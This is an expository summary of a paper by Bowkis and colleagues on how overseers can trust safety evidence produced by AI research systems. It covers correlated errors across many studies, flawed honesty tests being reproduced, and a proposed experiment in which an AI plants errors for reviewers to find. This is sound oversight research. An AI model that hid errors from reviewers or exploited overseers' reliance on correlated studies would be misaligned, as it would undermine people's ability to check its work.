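An overseer who can't check a claim directly may rely on many studies that support it. If AI systems carry out those studies, the systems may all make the same mistake. Bowkis and colleagues consider ten papers that each provide evidence that a new AI is safe. If each has a 20% chance of being misleading and the errors are independent, the chance that all ten are misleading is about 1 in 10 million. But if all ten rely on one assumption about how AI systems work, and that assumption has a 10% chance of being false, the chance that all ten are misleading could be at least 10%.

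This is the same problem as correlated checks, which reduce the effective sample size, but the correlations are harder to find. The people who review the AI systems' work may share biases, and the studies may use the same methods. Comparing the papers in pairs can miss a correlation. Suppose three papers are each wrong half the time, and the number of wrong papers is always zero or two. If one paper is wrong, each of the others still has a 50% chance of being wrong, but anyone who knows whether each of two papers is wrong can work out whether the third is.

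People may also overlook mistakes that a human researcher would not have made, or have too many papers to read carefully. An AI could select the most important papers, but the overseer would then have to trust its selection.

Using easier tasks to train AIs to do research has the limitation already seen in easy-to-hard experiments. Bowkis and colleagues imagine a developer who wants an AI to design good tests of honesty and trains it to predict the results of existing ones. Good predictions would show that the AI understands those tests. But if the tests don't measure honesty well, the AI might learn to design more tests with the same flaw.

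Bowkis and colleagues report no experiments, but they suggest several ways to test their argument. AI systems could work on research problems that people solved after the AI's training data ended, so the researchers would know the results and the AI would not. Another team could have an AI hide errors in a collection of papers and count how many the reviewers find with AI help. This would measure how well reviewers find planted errors, but they might do worse with errors that arise because everyone involved, including the people running the experiment, shares a false belief.
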